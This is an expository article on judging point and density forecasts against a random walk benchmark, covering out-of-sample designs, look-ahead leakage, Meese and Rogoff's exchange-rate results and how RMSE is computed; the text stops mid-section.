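# Comparing point and density forecasts with a random walk: RMSE, log predictive likelihood and the Diebold-Mariano test

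## Forecasts, errors and the out-of-sample test

Researchers who propose a new method for forecasting inflation, exchange rates or electricity prices usually compare it with a random walk, which forecasts that the next value will equal the latest one. They then report three numbers. The root mean squared error (RMSE) measures how far the method's point forecasts fell from the outcomes. The average log predictive likelihood measures how much probability its density forecasts gave to those outcomes. The third number comes from a test that Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano published in 1995, and it indicates whether the difference between the two methods could be due to chance. Software now automates much of this work. *Forecasting with Bayesian Panel Vector Autoregressions Using the R Package bpvars* (Sanchez-Martinez and Woźniak, 2026) presents a package for forecasting employment and unemployment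 in 189 countries, with routines that repeat the forecasting exercise on past data and score both point and density forecasts.

A point forecast is a single number offered as the prediction of a future value: inflation will be 2.1% next quarter. A density forecast, or predictive density, is a full probability distribution for the same value, perhaps a normal curve centred on 2.1 with a standard deviation of 0.4. The forecast origin is the date of the last data the forecaster has, and the horizon, h, is how many periods ahead of the origin the forecast looks. If $\hat{y}_{t+h|t}$ is the point forecast of $y_{t+h}$ made at origin t, the forecast error is

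$$e_{t+h} = y_{t+h} - \hat{y}_{t+h|t}$$

so a positive error means that the outcome came in above the forecast.

A loss function measures how bad a forecast was, given the outcome. Squared error is the usual choice for point forecasts, though Clark and McCracken (2010), in *Testing for Unconditional Predictive Ability*, also list absolute error and linex, which penalises errors in one direction more than in the other. For density forecasts, the loss is minus the log predictive likelihood. An average loss is hard to interpret alone, since a mean squared error of 0.2 may be excellent for one series and poor for another, so it is compared with the loss of a benchmark, a rival forecast of the same outcomes. Armstrong (2001), in *Evaluating Forecasting Methods*, treats testing against reasonable alternatives as the basis of evaluation. The random walk is often the benchmark because it has no parameters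 to estimate and is hard to beat on many economic series. The loss differential at each date is the benchmark's loss minus the model's loss, so positive values favour the model. Many papers subtract the other way round, so the sign is worth checking.

### A small example

Suppose a series equals 2.0 at date 0 and takes the values below at dates 1 to 10. The random walk's one-period-ahead forecast is the previous value. The model's is 1 plus 0.5 times the previous value, with both coefficients fixed before date 1.

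| Date | Outcome | Random walk forecast | Random walk error | Model forecast | Model error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4 | 2.0 | 0.4 | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 2.4 | -0.6 | 2.2 | -0.4 |
| 3 | 1.4 | 1.8 | -0.4 | 1.9 | -0.5 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 0.2 | 1.7 | -0.1 |
| 5 | 2.2 | 1.6 | 0.6 | 1.8 | 0.4 |
| 6 | 2.4 | 2.2 | 0.2 | 2.1 | 0.3 |
| 7 | 1.8 | 2.4 | -0.6 | 2.2 | -0.4 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 1.8 | -0.2 | 1.9 | -0.3 |
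| 9 | 2.2 | 1.6 | 0.6 | 1.8 | 0.4 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 2.2 | -0.4 | 2.1 | -0.3 |

The model forecasts that half of any departure from 2.0 will vanish by the next date, whereas the random walk forecasts that all of it will persist. The model's forecast was closer at six dates and the random walk's at three, and they tied at date 1. Ten observations are far too few for a real comparison, and the example uses ten only so that a reader can follow the arithmetic by hand.

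### Why the test uses fresh data

A flexible method can easily be made to fit past data. Fitting a line by least squares to the ten pairs of previous value and outcome in the table gives coefficients of about 1.73 and 0.10 instead of 1 and 0.5, and reduces the sum of squared errors from 1.33 to 1.12, or roughly 15%. A forecaster at date 0 could not have chosen those coefficients, so the improvement shows how well the line describes ten known points and very little about how well it would forecast date 11. Density forecasts have a similar problem. Chatfield (1998) observes in *Prediction Intervals* that forecasters' stated ranges tend to be too narrow, because forecasts are often less accurate on new data than the fit to old data would suggest.

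A forecaster wants to know the expected loss of the next forecast, which is unobservable. Clark and McCracken describe the standard way to estimate it, which economists call a pseudo-out-of-sample exercise. The researcher uses the first R of T observations for the initial estimation. At origin R she makes a forecast using only data up to that point, then moves forward one period and repeats until the data run out. With one-step forecasts this yields P = T − R errors, the evaluation sample, and their average loss estimates the expected loss. The exercise is "pseudo" because the researcher already knows the outcomes.

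A larger evaluation sample (P) gives more evidence about accuracy, while a larger estimation sample (R) gives better estimates and probably better forecasts. Clark and McCracken found little guidance in the literature on the best split. Published ratios of P to R ranged from 0.05 to 10, and equal halves were fairly common. Some researchers run the exercise over two different periods to check whether a forecasting advantage lasted.

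Atsushi Inoue and Lutz Kilian argued in 2004 that out-of-sample tests give no more protection against data mining (trying many specifications and reporting the winner) than in-sample tests with properly adjusted critical values, and that they detect real predictability less often. Clark and McCracken take this objection seriously. They think the best defence of out-of-sample tests is that errors recorded in sequence can reveal a relationship that changed partway through the sample, which an in-sample test cannot do by construction. This is a narrower claim than the common one that out-of-sample results are more trustworthy. Still, a researcher who repeatedly looks at the evaluation errors while adjusting a model has turned them into estimation data.

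### Estimation windows and overlapping forecasts

As the forecast origin moves forward, the researcher must decide which data to use to re-estimate the model. Suppose the first estimation window, R, is 60 months and the origin has reached month 100. An expanding window (also called recursive) uses months 1 to 100, and a rolling window uses the latest 60 months, 41 to 100. A fixed window uses months 1 to 60 throughout, so the coefficients never change, though the latest observations still enter as inputs. The expanding window gives the most precise estimates when the underlying relationship is stable. A rolling window drops data from old regimes, but its coefficient estimates are noisier. A fixed window takes less computation, which matters for large machine-learning models, but its coefficients become outdated. The choice also affects whether the test's p-value is valid when the model's coefficients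 are estimated.

The "fixed origin" setup that Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir (2022) describe in *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* differs from a fixed estimation window. In their setup the forecast origin never moves, so a single series supplies only one forecast for each horizon, and the result may reflect whatever happened in that one stretch of time. They generally prefer a rolling origin for practical work, and it can be used with any of the three estimation windows.

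Forecasting more than one period ahead brings two complications, the first of which concerns estimation. A model that predicts twelve months ahead is trained on pairs of an input and the outcome twelve months later. At origin t, the most recent usable input therefore dates from t − 12, because the outcomes for later inputs have not been observed yet. Researchers who include later pairs train the model on data that would not have been available at the time of the forecast. *bioLeak* (2026), a paper on diagnosing such errors, recommends extra separation between training and evaluation periods in some settings.

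The other complication is that multi-step forecast errors overlap. In the example, the two-step random walk errors are −0.2 at date 2 (1.8 against the 2.0 of date 0) and −1.0 at date 3 (1.4 against the 2.4 of date 1). Both include the fall of 0.6 between dates 1 and 2, so they are not independent. In general, neighbouring h-step errors of a random walk share h − 1 one-period changes. Agyekum and Obese (2026), in *Forecasting in the Fog*, compared eight methods of forecasting US inflation with an expanding window and obtained 204 forecasts at the twelve-month horizon, which cover only about 17 separate years.

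### First releases and revised data

Statistical agencies revise the figures they publish. The first estimate of US output for the first quarter of 2022 showed a fall of 1.4%, and the next two showed falls of 1.5% and 1.6%. Each version of a series is called a vintage, and the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis keeps an archive of vintages called ALFRED. A researcher who uses today's file for a test that starts in 2007 gives the model figures that no forecaster had at the time.

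Agyekum and Obese measured how data revisions affect forecast comparisons. They ran every method once on the data vintages available at each forecast origin and once on fully revised data, scoring both against the same revised inflation outcomes. The results for the simple methods hardly changed. But at the twelve-month horizon, a linear regression on nine economic variables had an RMSE of 1.776 on revised data, well below the random walk's 2.144. On the data available at the time, its RMSE was 2.170, slightly above the random walk's 2.141.

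That reversal calls for some caution, because the gap between the regression's real-time and revised errors is not statistically significant (p = 0.319). The paper also reports revisions to annual output growth of up to 15.1 percentage points, which it links to a benchmark update of the national accounts. Revisions that large look more like a change in the index's base year distorting the growth rates than like new information about the economy, and they may exaggerate the gap. Even so, the direction is plausible, because the regression relied on output and consumer-spending data, which agencies revise often, while the random walk used only the consumer price index, which barely changes after publication.

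Data revisions also affect the outcomes used to compute forecast errors, so the researcher has to choose which version to use. First releases suit a forecaster whose clients react to the announcement, while later figures are probably closer to what happened. Either choice is defensible if the researcher states it in the table and evaluates both methods against the same version.

### Look-ahead leakage

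Revised data are one case of a wider fault called look-ahead leakage, in which information from after the forecast origin gets into the forecast. Leakage often happens in a preparatory step that looks harmless. *Don't Push the Button!* (2024) gives the example of min-max scaling, which uses a series' lowest and highest values to map it onto the range from 0 to 1. In the example above, the lowest value up to date 2 is 1.8, so a forecaster at date 2 would scale that observation to 0. Scaling over the full series uses the 1.4 of date 3 as the minimum, and the same observation becomes 0.4. The scaled value now contains the information that the series will fall further. Hewamalage and colleagues give the same warning about smoothing a series, or splitting it into trend and cycle, before dividing it into estimation and evaluation samples. The remedy is to recompute every such quantity at each origin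 from past data only, and to tune settings on a separate validation period that ends before the evaluation sample begins.

How much leakage lowers a model's measured error depends on the validation design. Albelali and Ahmed (2025), in *Hidden Leaks in Time Series Forecasting*, trained a small neural network on 1,462 daily temperature records, cutting the series into overlapping input windows either before or after splitting it into training and test data. Cutting before splitting lowered the apparent RMSE by up to 20.5% (from 2.89 to 2.30) under ten-fold cross-validation, which predicts each tenth of the data from the other nine, including later ones. With a plain chronological split, the effect was typically under 5%. These percentages come from one series and one network, so they may not hold elsewhere. The smaller effect under a chronological split makes sense, though, because such a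 split has only one or two boundaries that windows can straddle.

Timestamps are harder to check. *The Hidden Look-Ahead* (Alfalah, 2026) studied weather-driven forecasts used to predict British electricity prices. Archives label each forecast with the time its weather model started running, but the forecast is published hours later. The American GFS model's 06:00 run appears at about 09:36 Greenwich time, before the day-ahead auction's winter deadline of 09:50. In summer, when the clocks go forward, the deadline moves to 08:50 Greenwich time, before the run appears. A researcher who selects the latest run started before the deadline therefore uses a forecast that had not yet been published by the deadline on 0.6% of winter days and 99.8% of summer days.

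Pretrained models can leak future information into a forecast through their trained weights, and cleaning the inputs cannot prevent this. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) calls the problem parametric leakage. For example, a forecast for January 2010 may use returns only up to December 2009 but come from a model trained on data through 2015. The forecast needs a cutoff date for the training data as well as for the inputs.

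Leakage does not always improve measured accuracy. In *Does Training on Future Data Pay?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) retrained models each year on US stock returns and, using identical input histories, compared versions trained up to the forecast date with versions trained beyond it. For the US market, the later versions had higher squared error in 18 of 20 combinations of model and horizon. With worldwide training data, the median effect was a small gain. Alfalah likewise found that the wrongly chosen inputs looked between 9% less accurate and 24% more accurate than the legitimate ones. A disappointing score therefore does not prove that a test was clean, and a leaky comparison has to be rerun because subtracting a few per cent from the winner's score cannot correct it.

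### Reading the results table

Published comparisons are usually tables with a row for each model or horizon. The excerpt below is from *ForeComp* (Shin and Schor, 2026), which reproduces an earlier evaluation of the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a long-running American poll. The forecasts are for US output growth from 1985 to 2007, and the benchmark is the no-change, or random walk, forecast. P-values are in brackets.

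| Horizon (quarters) | Survey RMSE, first release | Ratio to no-change | Survey RMSE, one quarter later | Ratio to no-change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.40 | 0.681 (0.000) | 1.69 | 0.778 (0.000) |
| 1 | 1.65 | 0.771 (0.001) | 1.82 | 0.826 (0.006) |
| 4 | 1.76 | 0.736 (0.004) | 1.95 | 0.742 (0.002) |

The ratio is the model's RMSE divided by the benchmark's, so values below 1 favour the model. At horizon 0, where forecasters predict the current quarter, the survey's RMSE was 32% lower than the random walk's when measured against first releases. It was only 22% lower when measured against figures published one quarter later, although the forecasts were the same and the dates almost the same. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if the two methods were equally accurate, and a printed 0.000 is a small value rounded to zero.

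For density forecasts, tables add a column with the difference in average log predictive likelihood, normally the model's minus the benchmark's, so values above 0 favour the model. A difference of 0.05 means that the model's density at the outcome was about 5% higher than the benchmark's on (geometric) average, since $e^{0.05} \approx 1.05$. Some tables report the sum over all dates instead, so with 100 forecasts the same result would appear as 5.

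Many papers report stars instead of p-values, and the meaning of the stars varies. Agyekum and Obese give one star for p below 0.10, which other fields would not count as significant. Their test compares each machine-learning method with a Phillips curve (a regression of inflation on unemployment), not with the random walk that appears in their accuracy tables a page or two earlier. A missing star can also mislead. In another of Shin and Schor's tables, a statistic of 2.79 for the survey against the random walk has no star, while 2.19 and 1.98 in the rows beneath it have one each. The 2.79 is well above the conventional 5% cutoff of 1.96, but Shin and Schor star only the two tests designed for short samples.

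## The random walk as benchmark

The no-change forecast in these tables comes from a model called the random walk, in which each value equals the previous one plus an unpredictable shock:

$$y_t = y_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t$$

The shocks $\varepsilon_t$ have mean zero, the same variance $\sigma^2$ at every date, and no correlation with one another. A random walk with drift adds a constant, $\mu$, to the right-hand side, so the series rises or falls by $\mu$ per period on average. Writing out h steps gives the forecasts:

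$$y_{t+h} = y_t + h\mu + \varepsilon_{t+1} + \dots + \varepsilon_{t+h}$$

At origin t the forecaster knows $y_t$ and expects every later shock to be zero, so the point forecast at horizon h is $y_t$ without drift and $y_t + h\mu$ with drift. The forecast error is the sum of h uncorrelated shocks, so its variance is $h\sigma^2$ and its standard deviation grows with the square root of the horizon. If the shocks are normal, the density forecast is a normal distribution centred on the point forecast with variance $h\sigma^2$.

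The meaning of "naïve" varies between fields. Most forecasters use it for the no-change forecast, but *Model-free quantification of time-series predictability* (2014) uses it for the average of all past observations.

### Setting the variance

The driftless point forecast needs no estimation, but the density forecast needs a value for $\sigma^2$, which the forecaster usually estimates as the average squared change before the origin. In the ten-date example this average is 0.204, so at date 10 the forecaster would centre the density for date 11 on the latest value, 1.8, with a standard deviation of 0.45. For date 14 the centre stays at 1.8 and the standard deviation doubles to 0.90.

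The average can use an expanding window, which treats the variance as constant, or a rolling one. Another option is to model the variance as changing over time, for example by giving recent squared changes more weight. The choice matters a great deal for series that alternate between calm and turbulent periods. Rogoff (1999), in *Monetary Models of Dollar/Yen/Euro Nominal Exchange Rates*, reports that the standard deviation of monthly changes in the yen and mark rates against the dollar, measured at three-year intervals, generally ranged from 2.4% to 3.5%.

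If a random walk benchmark uses a standard deviation of 3.5% in a period when the true value is 2.4%, and shocks are normal, its average log predictive likelihood is 0.11 lower than that of a density with the same centre and the correct standard deviation. If it uses 2.4% when the true value is 3.5%, the loss is 0.19. A rival model could therefore make the same point forecasts as the random walk and appear to put 12% or 20% more density on the outcomes only because it tracks the variance better. To show that economic variables improve the density forecast, a comparison has to model the variance the same way in the random walk and the rival model.

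Multiplying the variance by h further assumes that the changes are uncorrelated. In the example, the average squared four-period change is 0.154, far below the 0.816 that the formula gives. Seven overlapping changes are weak evidence, but the gap arises because rises in the data tend to be followed by falls, so changes partly cancel. A researcher can avoid the assumption by estimating the variance directly from past h-period changes, though few of these are independent when h is large.

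### Why it became the standard

Given what the forecaster knows, the expected squared error of any forecast f equals the variance of the outcome plus the squared distance between f and the expected outcome. The expected outcome therefore minimizes this error, and it equals the latest value if nothing the forecaster knows helps to predict the changes. This holds even if the shocks are not normal or their variance changes. Hewamalage and colleagues note that stock prices, wind speed and wind power all come close to this case. On such series, complex models mostly follow the data in the same way as the no-change forecast and improve on it by a few per cent at best, so their accuracy means little unless it is compared with that forecast.

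Economic theory gives a separate reason to expect near-random walks in asset prices. In many models of the exchange rate, today's rate depends partly on current economic conditions, or "fundamentals", and partly on the rate that traders expect next period:

$$s_t = (1-b)\,m_t + b\,E_t s_{t+1}$$

Here $s_t$ is the logarithm of the exchange rate, $m_t$ stands for fundamentals such as relative money supplies and incomes, and b is a discount factor between 0 and 1. Engel and West (2004), in *Exchange Rates and Fundamentals*, proved that if the fundamentals are themselves very persistent, $s_t$ approaches a random walk as b approaches 1. Suppose that growth in the fundamentals is predictable, with a fraction $\gamma$ of this period's growth carrying over to the next. Solving the equation forward gives the change in the exchange rate:

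$$\Delta s_t = \frac{\gamma(1-b)}{1-b\gamma}\,\Delta m_{t-1} + \frac{1}{1-b\gamma}\,\varepsilon_t$$

where $\varepsilon_t$ is now the unexpected part of growth in the fundamentals. Only the first term is predictable, and it vanishes as b approaches 1. The intuition is that with b near 1 the exchange rate depends mostly on the distant future, so traders have already priced in any growth they can foresee.

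With $\gamma = 0.5$ and $b = 0.5$, successive changes in the exchange rate have a correlation of 0.27, which a statistician could detect with about 55 quarters of data. With $b = 0.9$ the correlation is 0.05, and detecting it would take more than 1,600 quarters, or 400 years. Engel and West infer a quarterly $b$ of 0.97 to 0.98 from earlier studies' estimates of money demand.

This differs from the older efficient-markets theory, under which a currency with a higher interest rate should lose enough value to offset the extra interest, making exchange-rate changes predictable in principle. In Engel and West's model, changes may still be predictable, but the predictable part is too small to matter.

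Their evidence that the theorem explains actual exchange rates is indirect. They did not estimate a particular model and show that it generates a random walk, and they acknowledge that unobserved shocks could produce the same behaviour if those shocks follow random walks themselves. *Accounting for Exchange Rate Variability in Present-Value Models* assumes that both explanations may apply. *Exchange Rates and Fundamentals: Closing a Two-Country Model* replies to them directly and disputes the limiting case, arguing that in a standard model of two trading economies, a discount factor of exactly 1 implies joint movements of exchange rates and fundamentals that do not match the data.

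### Estimation error against a wrong restriction

Having no coefficients to estimate can make the driftless random walk the better forecast even of a series that is not a random walk. Take a series that returns very slowly to its mean:

$$y_t = c + 0.98\,y_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t$$

This is a first-order autoregression, or AR(1), and the random walk is the case with c = 0 and a coefficient of 1, known as a unit root. In each period the series closes 2% of its gap from the mean on average, and the random walk ignores that movement. For a coefficient $\phi$ the variance of the gap is $\sigma^2/(1-\phi^2)$, so ignoring the movement adds

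$$(1-\phi)^2\,\frac{\sigma^2}{1-\phi^2} = \frac{1-\phi}{1+\phi}\,\sigma^2$$

to the expected squared error. For $\phi = 0.98$ that is 0.0101$\sigma^2$, about 1% of the shock variance.

A forecaster who estimates c and $\phi$ avoids the error from the wrong restriction, but the estimates are imprecise. In large samples, estimating two coefficients on R observations adds about $2\sigma^2/R$ to the mean squared forecast error. This is roughly $0.02\sigma^2$ with 100 observations, twice the increase from the wrong restriction, and about $0.005\sigma^2$ with 400, half the increase from the restriction. The two increases are equal at around 200 observations, which is 50 years of quarterly data.

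Estimation probably adds more to the mean squared error than these figures. *Nearly Unstable Processes* (Chan, Ing and Zhang, 2019) shows that, for series with positive shocks, estimation adds $2\sigma^2/R$ when the coefficient is below 1 and $4\sigma^2/R$ when it is exactly 1, but that neither figure is a reliable approximation just below 1. *Averaging estimators for autoregressions with a near unit root* (Hansen, 2010) derives formulas for that region. In the example above, with 100 observations, its formula for the mean squared error added by using the random walk gives 0.0098, very close to 0.0101.

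Hansen compared a random walk with drift to an autoregression that also has a linear trend. Estimating the autoregression's three coefficients should add about $3\sigma^2/R$ to the mean squared error, but by his in-sample measure it adds $7.3\sigma^2/R$ when the true autoregressive coefficient $\phi$ is 1. Imposing the unit root gave the lower error whenever $R(1-\phi)$ was below 8.5. With 100 observations, that means any $\phi$ above 0.915. With 400 observations, or a century of quarterly data, it means any $\phi$ above 0.979, so the random walk with drift would still be slightly more accurate at 0.98.

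These differences are all small. A 1 per cent difference in mean squared error is about half a per cent in RMSE, which is too small to detect in most evaluation samples. A correct model can therefore lose narrowly to a random walk when there is too little data to estimate it precisely.

### Meese and Rogoff's experiment

The random walk owes much of its standing as a benchmark to Meese and Rogoff's *Empirical Exchange Rate Models of the Seventies* (1983). In the decade after the major currencies began to float in 1973, economists built models that explained past exchange rates fairly well. Meese and Rogoff tested whether these models could also explain exchange rates in data not used to estimate them.

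Meese and Rogoff (1983) studied the dollar's exchange rate against the mark, the yen and the pound, along with a trade-weighted average against ten currencies, using monthly data from March 1973 to June 1981. They first estimated each model on data up to November 1976 and forecast one, three, six and twelve months ahead. They then added one month of data at a time, re-estimating the models and forecasting again at each step. They called this "rolling regressions", though the window expanded. They used seasonally unadjusted data so that information from later months would not leak into the forecasts.

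Three of the competitors were structural models, meaning regressions based on economic theory. They explained the exchange rate by differences between the two countries in money supply, income, interest rates and expected inflation:

- The flexible-price monetary model assumes that goods prices adjust immediately, so that they cost the same in both countries.
- The sticky-price monetary model lets prices adjust slowly.
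- The Hooper-Morton model adds trade balances to the sticky-price model.

The comparison also included several single-series autoregressions, a random walk with drift, a vector autoregression (in which every variable depends on past values of all the others) and the forward rate, which is the price traders agree on today for a later exchange of currency.

Forecasting the exchange rate with a structural model normally requires forecasts of money, income and interest rates, so the model's poor performance could be blamed on errors in those forecasts. Meese and Rogoff ruled out this explanation by using the actual values of these variables, which no forecaster could have known in advance.

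The structural models still forecast less accurately than the random walk. The table gives RMSEs for versions of these models that use price levels instead of money supplies. The figures are approximately percentages because Meese and Rogoff worked with logarithms.

| Dollar rate | Months ahead | Random walk | Flexible-price | Sticky-price | Hooper-Morton |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mark | 1 | 3.17 | 3.31 | 3.78 | 3.68 |
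| Mark | 12 | 12.98 | 15.25 | 16.89 | 17.52 |
| Yen | 1 | 3.70 | 3.70 | 4.42 | 4.18 |
| Yen | 12 | 18.31 | 21.80 | 20.55 | 20.65 |
| Pound | 1 | 2.56 | 2.57 | 2.78 | 2.94 |
| Pound | 12 | 9.96 | 12.51 | 12.28 | 14.77 |
| Trade-weighted | 1 | 1.99 | 2.18 | 2.29 | 2.48 |
| Trade-weighted | 12 | 8.65 | 10.48 | 9.52 | 9.45 |

The result held with other estimation methods, measures of money, and forecast start and end dates, and with mean absolute error instead of RMSE. There were scattered exceptions. For example, the forward rate did better for the mark at twelve months, and a random walk with drift was about 0.5% better for the pound at six and twelve months but much worse for the yen.

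Meese and Rogoff ran no significance test because those available to them required restrictive assumptions such as independent errors. They argued that they did not need one because a model with a higher RMSE than the random walk cannot be significantly better than it. A higher RMSE does not, however, establish that the model is significantly worse. Rogoff (2008), in *Comment on "Exchange Rate Models Are Not As Bad As You Think"*, stressed that the 1983 paper had shown the random walk to be no worse than the models but had not proved it better.

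They also wrote that the benchmark may be as good a predictor as any, but "it does not predict well", and its RMSE of 18.3% for the yen a year ahead supports this. The yen figures also show the risk in the $h\sigma^2$ formula. Multiplying the one-month variance by twelve implies a twelve-month RMSE of 12.8%, so the actual error variance was about double what a density scaled up from one month would have given. However, the forecast period covers less than five separate years, and one long swing in the yen could account for the gap.

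Meese and Rogoff note that estimation error is a plausible reason for the failure of the autoregressions, since imposing a nearly correct restriction tends to improve forecasts. They tested the same explanation for the structural models in a companion chapter, *The Out-of-Sample Failure of Empirical Exchange Rate Models* (1983), by imposing a wide range of coefficient values from theory and earlier studies and estimating only the intercept. The models still failed to beat the random walk at horizons under twelve months, though some did better at longer horizons.

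Engel and West's theorem explains why fundamentals are of little use in *predicting* exchange rates, but it does not fully account for the structural models' failure either. Meese and Rogoff gave those models the realised fundamentals, including interest rates, which already reflect traders' expectations. Rogoff concluded in 2008 that a poor fit under those conditions must come from unstable coefficients, a misspecified model or some similar fault, not from discounting.

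### When the data are period averages

Meese and Rogoff took each month's mark, yen and pound rates from a single day because Working (1960), *Note on the Correlation of First Differences of Averages in a Random Chain*, had shown that if a daily price follows a random walk, its monthly averages do not. If each month had only two trading days, the change in the average from the first month to the second would contain half of the shock on day 4, and the change from the second to the third would contain the other half. This shared shock gives the two changes a correlation of 1/6. With 21 trading days, the correlation is about 0.25. A model fitted to monthly averages can exploit that correlation and beat the no-change forecast even though nobody can predict the daily price.

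The no-change forecast based on averages is also a poor use of the information available. If a price has climbed all month, the month's average lies below the final price, and the final price is the best guess for every later day. Benmoussa, Ellwanger and Snudden (2020), in *The New Benchmark for Forecasts of the Real Price of Crude Oil*, worked out how much this matters. Let a month have n trading days and let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of the daily shock. When the target is the average price h months ahead, the expected squared error of a forecast equal to the last daily price is

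$$\left((h-1)\,n + \frac{(n+1)(2n+1)}{6n}\right)\sigma^2$$

and a forecast equal to the last monthly average adds

$$\frac{(n-1)(2n-1)}{6n}\,\sigma^2$$

With n = 21 and h = 1, the two mean squared errors are 7.5$\sigma^2$ and 14.0$\sigma^2$, a ratio of 0.54. Simply replacing the average with the closing price would therefore appear to beat the random walk by 27% in RMSE. The extra error from using the average stays the same at every horizon while the rest grows, so the ratio rises to 0.88 at three months, 0.95 at six, 0.97 at twelve and 0.99 at twenty-four.

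Their results for the real price of US crude oil were close to the theory. Basing the no-change forecast on the closing price instead of the average price cut its one-month mean squared error by 40%, whereas studies that recommended combining several forecasts had often reported gains of 12% or less. Several models significantly outperformed the average-price benchmark, especially at short horizons. Only forecasts based on futures prices significantly outperformed the closing-price benchmark, and only at long horizons, so much of the apparent predictability of oil prices had come from the choice of benchmark.

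Where daily data exist, a researcher can easily avoid this problem by using the last daily value as the random walk forecast. The target can still be the average if that is what users care about. National output is a total over the quarter and has no closing value, so a researcher forecasting it can only bear in mind that the no-change forecast may be weak.

### Trends and seasons

When a series grows steadily, a model with a constant growth rate easily beats the driftless random walk. The random walk's mean squared error $h$ periods ahead contains an extra $h^2\mu^2$, where $\mu$ is the average growth per period, because the forecast misses $h$ periods of growth. Diebold and Kilian (1997), in *Unit Root Tests are Useful for Selecting Forecasting Models*, describe post-war US output with quarterly growth of 0.65% and a shock standard deviation of 0.99%. If output followed a random walk with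 those values, leaving out the drift would raise the mean squared error by 43% one quarter ahead and make it more than four times as large two years ahead.

Including a drift also adds error, because the drift has to be estimated. The standard estimate is the average past change, which depends only on the first and last observations and so is noisy. With R past changes, its error adds $h^2\sigma^2/R$ to the expected squared error. Drift is therefore worth including when $\mu^2$ exceeds $\sigma^2/R$, whatever the horizon. US output meets this condition after three quarters of data. For a currency with a monthly standard deviation of 3% and 100 months of data, the true drift would have to exceed 0.3% a month, or more than 3.5% a year, and few major currencies have moved that steadily. Rogoff (2008) accordingly considers the driftless version much harder to beat for exchange rates, and warns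 that studies that used a drift may have overstated the success of their models.

Seasonal series need a different no-change forecast, the seasonal random walk, which repeats the value from the same point in the last cycle:

$$\hat{y}_{t+h|t} = y_{t+h-s}$$

where s is the length of the cycle and h is no longer than s. *Short Term Load Forecasts of Low Voltage Demand* (2018), a study of local electricity use, has three versions for hourly data: the same hour yesterday (s = 24), the same hour a week ago (s = 168) and the same hour 52 weeks ago (s = 8,736). The ordinary random walk, by contrast, uses demand at three in the morning as its forecast for the evening peak. Beating it at that horizon requires only the knowledge that people sleep at night.

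### Series that return to a mean

Inflation, unemployment, interest rates and output growth tend to drift back towards some typical level, and for them the random walk can be too easy to beat. For an AR(1) with coefficient $\phi$, the random walk's mean squared error h periods ahead, divided by that of the best possible forecast, is

$$\frac{2}{1+\phi^h}$$

| Coefficient | 1 period | 4 periods | 12 periods | 36 periods |
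|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 1.01 | 1.04 | 1.12 | 1.35 |
| 0.90 | 1.05 | 1.21 | 1.56 | 1.96 |
| 0.50 | 1.33 | 1.88 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

The random walk's error variance is never more than twice that of the best forecast. At long horizons the best forecast is the mean, and its error variance is the variance of the series. The random walk's error is the difference between two almost uncorrelated values of the series, so its variance is about twice as large. Diebold and Kilian found the same limit in simulations.

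If the random walk's mean squared error is twice the model's, the model's RMSE is 0.71 times the random walk's. In the comparison of the Survey of Professional Forecasters with the no-change forecast of output growth, the survey's RMSE ratio at four quarters was 0.736. If growth in one quarter is little help in predicting growth a year later, forecasting the long-run average every time would have given a ratio of about 0.71. The significant p-value reported with the 0.736 shows that the survey beat a weak benchmark, but not whether it beat a constant forecast.

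The usual solution is to add a simple autoregression as a second benchmark, estimated on the same windows as the model. The random walk is a special case of this autoregression, which complicates significance tests between the two. Researchers disagree about how to estimate the autoregression when its coefficient is close to 1. Diebold and Kilian simulated trending series with coefficients from 0.5 to 1, samples of 25 to 1,000 observations and horizons of up to 100 periods. With a coefficient of 0.99, imposing a unit root gave better forecasts than estimating the coefficient in samples of up to about 600 observations, partly because small samples sometimes produced estimates above 1 and absurd long-range forecasts. They recommend testing for a unit root first and imposing it unless the test rejects it.

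Hansen disagrees because, in his calculations, that procedure does worse than plain estimation over most of the range of coefficients. He says that Diebold and Kilian missed this by looking only at values very close to 1 or far from it. He prefers a weighted average of the two forecasts. His results cover only one step ahead, while theirs are strongest at long horizons, so the results conflict less than the conclusions do. *Forecasting unstable processes* (2006) supports caution at long horizons, because correctly imposing a unit root improves forecasts modestly, while imposing one too many makes long-range forecasts much worse.

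The ten-date example shows why the second benchmark matters. The model's squared errors sum to 1.33, well below the random walk's 2.04. But the model's coefficients imply a long-run mean of 2.0, and predicting 2.0 at every date would have given a sum of 1.20.

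## Scoring point forecasts with RMSE

The comparisons so far have used sums of squared errors. Dividing such a sum by the number of forecasts, P, gives the mean squared error (MSE), and the square root of the MSE is the RMSE:

$$\text{MSE} = \frac{1}{P}\sum_t e_t^2 \qquad\qquad \text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\text{MSE}}$$

Taking the square root of the MSE puts it back in the units of the data, so an RMSE for inflation is in percentage points. In the ten-date example, the random walk's squared errors sum to 2.04, which gives an MSE of 0.204 and an RMSE of 0.452. The model's squared errors sum to 1.33, which gives an MSE of 0.133 and an RMSE of 0.365.

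A method can have a high RMSE because its errors lean in one direction or because they scatter widely. If $\bar{e}$ is the average error, the MSE splits exactly into the two parts:

$$\text{MSE} = \bar{e}^2 + \frac{1}{P}\sum_t (e_t - \bar{e})^2$$

The first term is the squared bias and the second is the error variance. In the example, the average error is −0.02 for the random walk and −0.05 for the model, so squared bias contributes 0.0004 to the random walk's MSE and 0.0025 to the model's. With only ten errors, averages this small could easily be due to chance. Nearly all the difference in MSE between the two methods comes from the variance.

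Separating bias from error variance helps a researcher decide what to fix. The driftless random walk, for example, has a large bias on a growing series, and a drift term removes most of it. A forecaster can also correct any method by adding its average past error to the next forecast, using only errors observed before the forecast origin. Like the drift term, this correction helps only if the bias is large compared with the noise in estimating it. Reducing the error variance is harder because it usually requires better information or a better model.

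### Matching the forecast to the score

A point forecast reduces a forecaster's full distribution to one number, and the best number depends on the score. For squared error, the best number is the mean, because the expected squared error is the variance of the outcome plus the squared distance between the forecast and the mean.

Raising a forecast by a small amount δ increases the absolute error by δ if the outcome lies below the forecast and reduces it by δ if the outcome lies above. Raising the forecast therefore reduces the expected absolute error when the outcome is more likely to lie above it than below, and lowering the forecast helps in the opposite case. Neither change helps at the median, where the two probabilities are equal.

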